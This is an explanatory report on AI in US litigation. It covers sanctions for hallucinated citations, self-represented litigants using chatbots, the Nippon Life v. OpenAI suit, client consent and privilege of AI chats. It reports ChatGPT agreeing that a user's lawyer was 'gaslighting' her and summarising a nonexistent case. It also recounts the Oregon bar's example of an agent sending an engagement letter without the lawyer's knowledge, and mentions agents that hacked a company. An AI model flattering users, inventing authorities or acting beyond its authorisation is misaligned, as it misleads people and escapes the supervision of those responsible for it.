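A lawyer is his client's agent, so a client can lose a case because of the lawyer's mistakes. The US Supreme Court accepted this in *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), reasoning that the client had freely chosen the lawyer. Judges often try to avoid that result when the client did nothing wrong. The Sixth Circuit had no evidence that Whiting took part in the misconduct, so it did not sanction him, though he still lost his appeals. The asylum seekers in *Lnu* won despite the fake cases in their brief.

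Clients can still suffer in less direct ways. Howe's client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs before the court would consider his sentence. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, both sides cited cases that AI had invented. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the judge removed all four lawyers in June 2026, so both sides had to start again with new lawyers.

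A court can also limit how a party corrects a filing. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 ruling that let a defendant refile a motion without the hallucinated citations but barred it from adding new authority or argument in their place. If the consultant's lawyer had filed the case his AI agent invented and received the same order, she could not have replaced it with a real case that made the same point.

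In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute, a New York federal court ended the case by entering judgment against a defendant whose lawyer had repeatedly cited false cases. His brief asking the judge to dismiss the claims contained 13 fake citations and made-up quotations from eight real cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that he cited more false cases when the judge ordered him to explain himself, and again in a new brief.

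The argument for such a severe sanction is that the other side should not have to keep paying to expose fakes. The client could also have replaced the lawyer after the first warning, but only if someone told the client about it. The judges in *Mata* and in Wilson's federal case required the lawyers to tell their clients about the sanctions, and any court considering ending a case should require that notice much earlier. Once the case is lost, the client's main remedy is to sue the lawyer for malpractice. The client must usually prove that the case would otherwise have succeeded, and a judgment is worth little if the lawyer cannot pay.

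### What makes a penalty heavier or lighter

The number of fake citations is a poor guide to the penalty. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeals court imposed a $5,000 penalty for papers with 23 fake citations, the same amount as in *Mata*, which had far fewer. Sethi and Rounds lost six months of practice over a handful of errors.

Candour explains more of the difference in penalties. The Ninth Circuit wrote that Sethi and Rounds might have received a lighter penalty if their correction had disclosed the use of AI and apologised. In August 2026, a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred him to the state bar. Law360 reported the case under the headline *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

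It is practical for courts to reward honesty because they can rarely prove how an error got into a brief. The Ninth Circuit wants lawyers to report an error immediately and disclose its source, but a lawyer who has just discovered a fake case may not yet know where it came from. The safest course is to tell the court at once that the case does not exist and that he is investigating, rather than guess at an innocent explanation as Sethi did.

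An incomplete correction can be worse than none. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers' side deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had been cited to support. The court called this a coverup. The penalties came to $110,204.38, the largest total Vaquill found in any American case involving a lawyer.

Courts also weigh repetition heavily. Egli had already been publicly censured for lack of candour, and a trial court had suspended Irion for five years while the *Whiting* appeals, which challenged earlier sanctions, were under way. In *LeTennier* the lawyer cited many of the fake cases after he knew of the problem, and the New York State Bar Association notes that the judges were unimpressed by his argument that 90% of his citations were accurate. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case after three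 faulty filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Harm to others can also increase the penalty. The $15,000 fines in *Whiting* reflected misconduct across three appeals, in which the judges had to verify every citation themselves. In *Farris*, the court considered the misconduct worse because Howe was representing a poor defendant at public expense.

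### Do sanctions deter lawyers?

The Sixth Circuit set its fines at $15,000 because it thought the steady stream of new cases showed that smaller fines had failed. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* had reasoned the same way a year earlier and removed the lawyers from the case instead of fining them, as Esquire Solutions' *Federal Court Turns Up the Heat on Attorneys Using ChatGPT for Research* explains. But more cases do not prove that fines have no effect, because lawyers and litigants were also using AI far more, and there might have been even more cases without the fines.

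New cases have since become less frequent. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before, but with fewer errors to catch.

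Part of the fall may also disappear as he finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 earlier cases in a database that held only about 712 at the end of 2025. If he sorts cases into quarters by decision date, he must have added over 200 older cases since then, and the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. In the United Kingdom, the number of entries was still climbing quickly, from 76 on 3 September in Lee (2026), *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, to 100 eight weeks later. If models now misquote real cases instead of inventing new ones, fewer of their errors will be caught.

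The median penalty of $3,000 is a weak deterrent on its own. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee could skip four hours of checking and spend them on work worth $400 an hour. He would gain $1,600 on each brief, so a $3,000 fine would outweigh the gain only if he expected to be fined for more than half of his briefs. His real risk is almost certainly much lower. The other consequences are more frightening, such as paying the opponent's fees, losing the client or having his name in a published opinion for the rest of his career.

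Lawyers who bill by the hour are less tempted to leave an AI's draft unchecked, because they can charge for the checking. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal commentator Joe Patrice predicts that AI will push firms to charge per item instead. According to the article, this could tempt lawyers to accept a first draft. Patrice also worries about AI agents that do a whole legal job, because even careful lawyers will miss mistakes in steps they never saw.

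Many of the lawyers in these cases do not seem to have weighed the risk. Howe did not know his software well, and Sethi relied on a ban that his staff ignored. A larger fine would not have changed what either believed about the draft, although it might have persuaded them to check it anyway. A rule that applies before filing could affect such lawyers more directly. Lawyer Ex Machina also describes Shay Elbaum's proposal to make everyone who cites an unpublished case attach a copy. A lawyer cannot attach a case that does not exist, so he would discover an invented one before the judge did. He would still have to read the copy to find a false quotation.

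## Who answers when a litigant uses AI instead of a lawyer?

A litigant who uses AI instead of a lawyer is solely responsible for everything she files. A judge can strike her papers, fine her or end her case, but she has no law licence to lose and often has little money to collect. So far, the companies that supply the AI have had to answer only for false advertising, although an insurer is now asking a court to extend their responsibility beyond that.

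Suppose the judge refuses to dismiss the trade secret case against the consultant, who can no longer afford her lawyer. She decides to represent herself, which American lawyers call appearing *pro se*, and has her AI agent draft the next motion.

### What a judge can do to her

Rule 11 now applies to the consultant directly, so she must sign the motion and make the reasonable inquiry herself. If she signs a motion that makes a baseless legal argument, a federal judge may fine her under Rule 11, which the judge could not do while a lawyer represented her.

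US courts usually read self-represented litigants' papers generously, so a judge would probably forgive a mislabeled claim. An invented case is harder to excuse, because anyone can look up a citation in a free online database.

DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* reports that three in five cases in Charlotin's database of AI errors involve self-represented litigants. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed only about 17% of federal civil suits in 2025. The comparison is rough because the database also covers state and foreign courts, where many more people may represent themselves.

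Most of these litigants receive light penalties. Charlotin records that in October 2025 an Indiana appeals court upheld the orders a mother was appealing and warned litigants to verify AI citations. She had admitted preparing her papers with ChatGPT, and they cited many nonexistent authorities. In *Berg v. United Airlines*, a federal court in Colorado struck a passenger's filings, which contained untraceable cases and what looked like an AI-generated medical report. An Ohio appeals court went further in *Eldridge*, refusing to let a woman correct a petition with hallucinated cases and dismissing it, though the petition was weak and might have failed anyway. That same month, a federal court in Mississippi held a self-represented litigant in civil contempt.

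Courts rarely fine self-represented litigants over their use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 Americans fined between mid-2023 and March 2026, while the database holds hundreds of American cases involving such litigants. The fines can also be small. A Quebec court imposed one of C$750 for three fabricated cases.

Poverty explains some of this leniency, but perhaps less than expected. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined federal complaints by self-represented plaintiffs and flagged those whose wording resembled AI writing. Only 27% of the flagged complaints came from people whose court fee was waived because of poverty. The rest could presumably have paid a modest fine.

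Losing the case is the more serious threat. The judge could enter judgment for the company, since dismissal would not hurt the consultant, who is the defendant. Federal courts can also require people who file repeatedly to get a judge's permission before filing anything new, which works even against someone with no money.

### Who may act for her

The consultant may represent herself, but she may not choose just anyone to represent her. Every US state reserves the practice of law for licensed people, and anyone else who practises it commits *unauthorised practice of law*. Illinois defines the practice of law especially broadly, and the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes that definition in its complaint against OpenAI. It includes preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law.

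Courts and bar authorities commonly distinguish legal advice from general legal information. Telling the consultant how many days she has to reply to a complaint is information, but reading her emails and telling her which defence to raise is advice, because it applies the law to her facts. Representation goes further and includes signing papers or addressing the judge for someone else. A federal statute lets parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel", so a friend who isn't a lawyer can't represent them.

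The main justification for requiring lawyers to be licensed is that an incompetent representative can ruin a client's case. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a paper that a plaintiff's unlicensed representative had signed. The judges wanted to protect litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders" (quoted in Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Licensing also gives the court someone it can discipline. But an 1842 New Hampshire law gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise.

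The restriction is strictest for companies, because a corporation can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. If the consultant had done business through a corporation, the corporation could not have defended itself without a lawyer, even with an AI agent's help.

The consultant breaks no rule by having software draft her own motion, but the software's supplier might be practising law without a licence. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a website that prepared bankruptcy papers had done so. Besides copying customers' answers onto a form, the site chose which legal exemptions to claim for them. A chatbot that reads the consultant's correspondence, picks a defence and writes the argument does considerably more than the site did. The supplier's best reply is that the consultant decides what to file, as she would after reading a self-help book.

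If an AI agent files a litigant's motion as well as drafting it, it may be unclear whether she has signed it. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing made through a person's electronic account counts as signed if it bears her name and she authorised it. If she reads the motion and tells the agent to upload it, the software only delivers it. If the agent files a motion she knows nothing about, she can argue that it is unsigned. That argument would be much weaker if she had given the agent her password and told it to "keep the case moving". Many federal courts also require self-represented litigants to get permission before filing electronically.

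### The avatar in a New York appeal

In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, a 74-year-old representing himself in an employment dispute, tried to have an AI-generated speaker present his argument to a New York appeals court, the Appellate Division's First Department. He had permission to play a recorded video because, he said, a medical condition made it hard for him to speak at length, but he had not told the court that the speaker would be artificial.

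The video opened with a younger man in a jumper, who greeted the judges and called himself a humble *pro se*. Within seconds, Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels interrupted to ask whether the man was counsel for the case. Dewald replied that he had generated the figure and it was not a real person. She had the video switched off, told him she did not appreciate being misled, and pointed out that he had been able to hold conversations of over half an hour with the court's staff. She also suspected him of using the hearing to promote a business. Dewald then argued the appeal himself.

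He later apologised to the court. He told the Associated Press that he had wanted to present his case without his usual mumbling and stumbling, and that he had first tried to make a replica of himself but ran out of time.

The judge objected that the court had agreed to a recording and received something else. She did not rule that an avatar practises law, which would have been difficult to argue because the avatar was delivering Dewald's own case and he was in the room to answer for it. A litigant who cannot speak might therefore get permission to use a synthetic voice if they explained beforehand exactly what it was.

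### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

Joshua Browder founded DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to an online legal service. In early 2023, he planned to use an earpiece to tell a defendant in traffic court what to say. He dropped the plan after, by his account, state bar officials warned him that he could go to jail.

The FTC then pursued the company over its advertising. DoNotPay had called its product "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate valid legal documents in no time. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not hired or retained any lawyers.

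DoNotPay settled, and the FTC finalised its order in early 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limitations. It may no longer claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

The order does not prohibit DoNotPay from drafting legal documents, and it gives nothing to a court or an opponent who had to deal with a bad one. A supplier can avoid a similar order by promising less. OpenAI, for example, says that ChatGPT's users agree not to rely on it as a substitute for professional advice. A federal court in Chicago is now considering whether that is enough to protect a supplier from claims by its users' opponents.

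### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The dispute began in 2021, when Nippon Life's American subsidiary stopped Graciela Dela Torre's disability benefits. She sued, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT, asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and was told that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case.

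The judge refused, saying that second thoughts were not a valid reason. Dela Torre meanwhile started another lawsuit and added Nippon Life to it. By March 2026 she had filed 44 motions and similar papers in that suit, plus 14 requests for the court to accept disputed facts as established. One paper cited a decision that does not exist. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the decision, the chatbot supplied a summary.

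On 4 March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI, without naming Dela Torre as a defendant. It claims that OpenAI induced her to break the settlement, helped her misuse court procedures out of revenge, and practised law in Illinois without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order banning OpenAI from practising law in the state.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool, and that dealing with bad arguments was the job of the judge in her own cases. It also argued that a program that predicts words cannot knowingly induce anyone to break a contract.

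Nippon Life replies that the knowledge and intent in question are OpenAI's. It alleges that OpenAI trained the model to behave as it did and knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon Life also cites Gervais and Nay's work on "phantom agents" to argue that software can show the persistence and planning that courts associate with intent. As support, it points to a report in which OpenAI called AI agents that hacked another company "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough to show intent and that the software would have to desire the outcome.

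Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a legal aid while describing it as a word predictor. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a tool can be useful without understanding the law, as a law book is. But unlike a law book, ChatGPT can read a lawyer's letter and draft a motion in response.

The claim about the broken settlement looks weak given the dates Nippon Life itself provides. On 3 January 2025, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and she began using ChatGPT for legal help on about 7 January. ChatGPT may have encouraged her, but it did not give her the idea. Nippon Life argues more persuasively that a layperson with injured hands could not have filed so much without ChatGPT, but it must still prove that OpenAI knew what the filings were for.

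OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to rule out tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?* quotes a commentator who thinks the change could help Nippon Life, because it suggests OpenAI knew of a problem and could have acted sooner. But federal evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later precaution to prove earlier fault.

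The licensing claim has the most far-reaching implications. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, and Kalish considers it the obvious fit. Nippon Life instead relied on an older act written for unlicensed individuals, which makes it easier for OpenAI to reply that ChatGPT is not a person. It is also odd for Nippon Life, Dela Torre's opponent, to ask the court to cut off her help under laws that exist largely to protect people like her from bad advice.

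The judge had not ruled on OpenAI's request when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and appears not to have ruled by early December. If Nippon Life wins, developers will probably stop their chatbots from drafting court papers for the public. A bill that New York legislators were considering in March could have a similar effect. *Big Law Grapples* describes it as a ban on legal advice from generative AI, but *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, with a right for affected users to sue. The bill would leave much more help available if the second description is correct.

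### More people in court, few of them winning

Far more Americans are suing without a lawyer than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports counts by researchers Levy and Shah, who found that self-represented litigants filed about 23,000 new federal suits a year between 2005 and 2022, then 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. In 2026, they had already filed 29,323 by May.

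Cohen-Sasson found a similar jump in 2.8 million federal filings, where the self-represented share of plaintiffs rose from 11.3% to 16.9%. The number of suits with lawyers fell by only 3%, so most of the new self-represented plaintiffs do not seem to have been choosing AI over a lawyer they would otherwise have hired. The increase was large in civil rights cases and close to zero in intellectual property, which may be too technical for most people to attempt without a lawyer, even with AI.

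None of this proves that AI caused the increase. Cohen-Sasson detected AI-style drafting in about 14% of the complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely instead of on a court form, over and above the false-alarm rate from before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* gives a figure of one in five from Levy and Shah's study. But returning to the old average would require removing about 35% of recent self-represented suits. So AI drafting probably explains only part of the increase, unless many people rewrite what the chatbot gives them or use it only for advice.

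Self-represented litigants rarely won before AI, and those who use it still rarely win. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, courts dismissed 61% of the finished cases with AI-style complaints and 54% of the others, even though the AI-style complaints cited more law. Too few cases reached a judgment to compare the groups, with about three wins in 47 for the AI group and 28 in 333 for the rest. These figures leave out settlements, where a well-drafted complaint may help most. People who use AI may also have weaker cases to begin with.

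Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to justice from "access to drafting", meaning the ability to produce a complaint that a court will accept for filing. Access to drafting still has some value, because a person whose claim is rejected has at least had a judge consider it. And if the number of suits rises by 50% while the success rate stays the same, 50% more people will win something they were owed. Without an AI draft, the consultant, who faces a company with lawyers, may realistically file no motion at all.

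Other people bear much of the burden. Nippon Life estimates its own costs at about $300,000, which it has little prospect of recovering from Dela Torre. A large insurer can absorb that, but a small landlord or a former spouse could not. Judges also have to read the filings, and flaws take longer to find in a polished brief than in a handwritten one. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that judges there said filings had become cleaner but more voluminous, and now needed more checking.

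Banning AI help would reduce this burden, but it would also keep people with good claims from being heard. Strict limits on the length and number of filings would do less damage, since an honest litigant seldom needs to file as many as 44 motions. Neither measure would replace a lawyer's advice not to file, which may be the part of the job that chatbots do worst. Dela Torre's own lawyer gave her that advice in writing, and if Nippon Life's account is right, she disregarded it because a chatbot agreed with her.

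## What must clients be told, and what must they agree to?

A US lawyer needs a client's informed consent before he puts her confidential information into an AI system that might expose it. He can usually use AI in his work for her without asking, though he sometimes has to tell her. Letting an AI agent write to her, or to others on her behalf, is a separate step, and her consent alone does not make it proper. Clients can also expose their own confidential information, as Dela Torre may have done when she uploaded her lawyer's letter to ChatGPT.

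Three of the ABA's Model Rules matter most. Rule 1.6 bars a lawyer from revealing information about a client's case unless she gives informed consent, the work implies her permission, or a listed exception applies. Her consent is informed only if the lawyer has first explained the material risks and reasonable alternatives. Rule 1.4 requires him to keep her reasonably informed and to consult her about his methods. Rule 1.2 lets her decide the goals of the case, including whether to settle.

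### Putting a client's documents into an AI system

The lawyer let an AI agent read some of the consultant's documents so that it could draft a motion. Some AI systems learn from what people enter and may later reproduce it for someone else. ABA Formal Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before entering client information into a tool whose design creates that risk. The risk exists even within one firm, because a shared system could reveal the consultant's secrets in a colleague's work for another client.

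The State Bar of California requires informed consent for any AI system that may present material risks to confidentiality or security. That includes a system that never learns from its users but stores their documents insecurely. A lawyer who enters no client information, and only asks what usually counts as protecting a trade secret, needs no consent under either standard.

The disputed cases involve paid tools whose providers promise to delete documents soon and not to train on them. Leben, in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, argues that lawyers can often use such tools for ordinary client information without asking the client. The ABA accepted unencrypted email in 1999, although system administrators could open the messages. The official comment on Rule 1.6 also requires only reasonable efforts, judged by factors that include the sensitivity of the information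 and the cost and difficulty of extra safeguards. Leben worries that ethics committees will treat the most secure product as the minimum, which would shut out small firms that cannot negotiate their own contracts.

His reading fits the rule better than a blanket demand for consent. But it assumes that the lawyer enters only the information the task requires, and an AI agent with access to a firm's files can open far more. California's guidance therefore tells lawyers to limit that access, partly to keep one client's information out of another client's case.

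Lawyers may also disclose a private file to an AI tool without uploading it. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder on his own computer that held Airbnb's confidential documents. A protective order, which limits what a party may do with the other side's evidence, required him to certify safeguards in writing before submitting such material to an AI tool. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December a magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the documents, barred him from using AI on them and made him pay Airbnb's expenses for the sanctions motion.

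The ruling interprets one court order, not Rule 1.6, but a lawyer who connects an AI agent to his file server would still be unwise to rely on Tillman's argument. Tillman also admitted that he could not certify what happened in the provider's backups, and most small law firms could not either.

### Using AI in the client's work

Even if the lawyer's tool is secure enough to satisfy Rule 1.6, Opinion 512 requires him to tell the consultant about the AI if she asks, if their agreement requires it, or if its output will influence a significant decision in her case. He need not mention that software suggested a clearer opening paragraph, but if he recommends settling because an AI model estimated her chance of losing at 70%, he should tell her where the number came from.

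California's guidance is vaguer. A lawyer "must consider" telling the client how he intends to use AI and what the benefits and risks are, so a lawyer who considers it and decides against it has apparently complied. But he must follow any instruction from the client that restricts AI, and he must make sure she understands who is giving her legal advice.

A lawyer's use of AI can also affect her bill. A California lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the time he actually spent, so if AI cuts the time for a draft from fifteen hours to five, she pays for five. He may pass on the cost of an AI service he bought specifically for her case if the fee agreement allows it, but he needs her informed written consent to add a markup.

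### Letting an AI agent write to her or for her

No Model Rule deals specifically with AI agents that send messages for a client. Some messages need the client's decision no matter who writes them. Under Rule 1.2, a lawyer cannot offer the opposing party $12,000 to end a case unless the client has agreed to the offer, and neither can an AI agent in the lawyer's office. Other messages, such as an email moving a phone call to Thursday, need no special consent because the client hired the lawyer to handle such things.

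Between those extremes, the lawyer's duty to supervise matters more than the client's agreement. California's guidance bars lawyers from letting AI agents send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review, and it makes no exception for clients who have agreed. That is sensible, because a client who accepts a risk to her own secrets still can't do her lawyer's checking for him.

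Messages to the client need similar care. Suppose she emails to ask whether to delete the leaked price list, and an AI agent answers "yes" in her lawyer's name. She might destroy evidence on advice that no lawyer gave. The California guidance prohibits AI agents from communicating legal advice without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer. Whether a message must also be labeled as AI-written is a separate question.

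### Why a line in the engagement letter may not be enough

Opinion 512 rejects general wording in the letter a new client signs, such as "We may use AI tools in your matter," as informed consent. The Illinois ARDC, the state agency that disciplines lawyers, repeats the ABA's requirement that the lawyer give the client his best judgement about why he is using the tool. He must also tell her what kinds of information he will enter, how others could use it against her, and how she could benefit.

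The consultant could not have judged any of this on the day she signed, because her lawyer had not yet chosen a tool or seen her emails. He would have done better to tell her later which product he wanted to use, that he would give it her correspondence with the company, that the provider would keep the correspondence for thirty days, and that a leak could reveal how little she would settle for. He could then have offered to have a paralegal do the work instead for an extra $900.

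Leben points out that the ABA's warning is about the quality of consent and does not require consent every time. The sentence in the letter can still serve as notice. But notice may soon be all that lawyers can offer for some software, because a client who has no way to refuse has not meaningfully consented, even if she signs. The Illinois ARDC expects that lawyers may be unable to switch off some built-in AI features, and it advises them to rely on business-grade safeguards where clients cannot realistically opt out.

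### The engagement letter that nobody meant to send

An AI agent can also lead someone to think she has a lawyer before any lawyer has heard of her. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) allows Oregon lawyers to use software that talks to the public on a law firm's behalf, subject to conditions.

In the bar's example, a lawyer gives an AI system the goal "engage a person to become a client". The system creates one AI agent to collect information, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the details in the firm's records. One of them may decide that sending the letter would serve the goal, and send it without telling the lawyer.

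In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what she reasonably believes. Suppose that, just after the company sued her, the consultant had described her problem on a firm's website and received such a letter. She signs it and stops looking for a lawyer. A defendant in federal court usually has 21 days to respond, but the firm does not know she exists and misses the deadline. She would have a strong argument that the firm owed her the same competence, diligence and communication as any client. According to the Oregon State Bar, a chatbot that sounds like a lawyer could create the same belief without a letter.

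Even if she never becomes a client, the firm has duties to her as a prospective client under Rule 1.18. It may not use or reveal what she told the chatbot, except as it could with a former client's information. If she disclosed something damaging, the firm generally cannot act for the company against her in the same dispute or a closely related one. The ABA's version lets a firm avoid this disqualification by screening off the lawyer who received the information, but only if he took reasonable steps to learn no more than he needed. It is hard to prove he took those steps if the chatbot invites people to tell their whole story.

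The Oregon State Bar recommends clear disclaimers and an automatic alert to a responsible lawyer, who should promptly read the chatbot's conversation with the person. That lawyer, or trained staff, should determine whether the firm now has a client or owes other duties, and then either proceed with the case or tell the person that the firm does not represent her. If she has revealed enough information, the firm should enter her in its conflict-checking system. A lawyer should also interview her before taking her on, because a chatbot may fail to detect that someone is too distressed to choose a lawyer sensibly.

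The firm should also investigate the vendor and any other companies whose programs the product relies on, and confirm that client information is secure. That may mean encrypting it, keeping it out of training data and separating one client's information from another's. Lawyers should review the chatbot's messages, correct any false claims about the firm's experience and prevent it from giving legal advice. They should repeat these checks as the product changes. The bar also considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval before an AI agent acts or learns on its own.

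That approval step would have stopped the consultant's letter. A disclaimer probably would not have helped much, since a notice that "this chat does not make us your lawyers" is weak against a later letter offering to represent her. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, also notes that disclaimers may not address every risk. It adds that the opinion does not cover consumer protection law or the contractual effect of an AI agent quoting a fee. If the software offers to defend her for a flat $3,000 and she accepts, the firm may struggle to charge more, for the same reasons that any business can be bound by its software's offer.

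### Recording the conversation

Lawyers and clients now also use AI to record and summarise their conversations. In Formal Opinion 2025-6, dated 22 December 2025, the New York City Bar Association concluded that a lawyer needs the client's consent before recording a call with an AI tool, even though New York law generally lets one party to a call record it secretly (MyShingle, *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording*, 2025). Two lawyers writing for CLM attribute the stricter standard to the profession's ban on deception. A lawyer who recorded without consent would be at fault mainly for failing to warn the client.

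Even after she consents, he must check the AI's transcript and summary for accuracy, know where the provider stores the recording and for how long, and be able to retrieve it if a court requires it. If the tool stores voiceprints to tell speakers apart, he must also comply with laws on biometric data.

He should first ask whether recording is wise. Lawyers quoted in the ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* warn that AI tools transcribe jokes, mistakes and offhand remarks that an opponent may later obtain. 2Civility, an Illinois website on legal professionalism, adds that lawyers may stop thinking aloud about weaknesses in a case and clients may hold back sensitive details. A handwritten note of the consultant's call would leave out her angry joke about ruining the company.

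The client may be the one recording, perhaps with a personal AI agent that joins all her calls. The City Bar allows a lawyer to ask her not to record, to restrict AI use in the retainer agreement, and to warn her of the risks. The warning is probably the most useful, because she may not know that a copy of the conversation on an AI company's servers could weaken her right to keep it from the other side.

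### When clients ask AI on their own

Two legal protections can keep a client's AI conversations from an opponent. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The *work product doctrine* covers material prepared for a lawsuit, though a court can sometimes order a party to hand it over. Both are separate from the lawyer's duty under Rule 1.6, so a lawyer can satisfy that rule and still lose an argument about privilege.

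In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan refused both protections to Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges. After Heppner learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defences and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

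Rakoff rejected privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties. Heppner had also consulted Claude on his own initiative, and sending the results to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a professional assisting them, as an accountant sometimes does. Rakoff also rejected work product protection because, in his view, the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and these documents came from Heppner.

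On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in which the plaintiff represented herself. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not reveal anything to an adversary. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that the judge did not address attorney-client privilege.

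Other courts extended this protection. In March, a Colorado federal court protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI materials in *Morgan v. V2X* but ordered him to name any AI platform he had used for confidential information. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Justice Fischer of a New York trial court followed *Morgan* and blocked a subpoena that would have required OpenAI to hand over a self-represented defendant's prompts and drafts.

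*Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas ruling from the previous day, went further because the party had a lawyer. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Texas rule protects material prepared "by or for a party", which includes a party's own notes. The judge still ordered the release of pages that were not work product, and a list of every document from the other side that the party had shared with ChatGPT.

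A Massachusetts court agreed with *Heppner* on 16 June, three days before Lee and colleagues called it a "lone outlier". Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v Seaside* (2026) describes the case, a dispute over the sale of a petrol station. The plaintiff's romantic partner had uploaded documents to ChatGPT and used it to write a response letter, which the plaintiff's lawyer had not asked for. The judge ordered the plaintiff to produce the material and suggested, without deciding, that the plaintiff's own unsupervised chats might also have been unprotected.

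The courts disagree mainly about whose thinking the work-product doctrine protects. In civil cases the Texas and Michigan view seems stronger, because the federal rule, like the Texas one, covers documents prepared by a party as well as by her lawyer. Work product also usually stays protected when shared with an outsider, unless an adversary is likely to see it. Privilege is easier to lose, since sharing a lawyer's advice with almost any outsider can destroy it.

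So the AI chats the consultant has had since she began representing herself are probably protected as work product, although none of these rulings binds her judge in California. Her earlier chats are at greater risk. Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers told him by entering it into Claude. If the consultant pasted in her lawyer's advice and asked whether it was right, a court following Rakoff would treat the advice itself as no longer privileged.

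A client's AI agent raises a harder problem, because it can read her lawyer's emails without her choosing to share them. If a court combined Rakoff's view of AI companies with the Kansas view of folder access, she could lose the privilege in years of advice by connecting her mailbox. That would go too far, since email providers can also open messages and nobody thinks that using email gives up the privilege. But none of these judges had to decide the question. A careful lawyer would ask at the first meeting whether the client has connected an AI agent to her mailbox, and offer a separate channel for advice if she has.

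### Deloitte's refund

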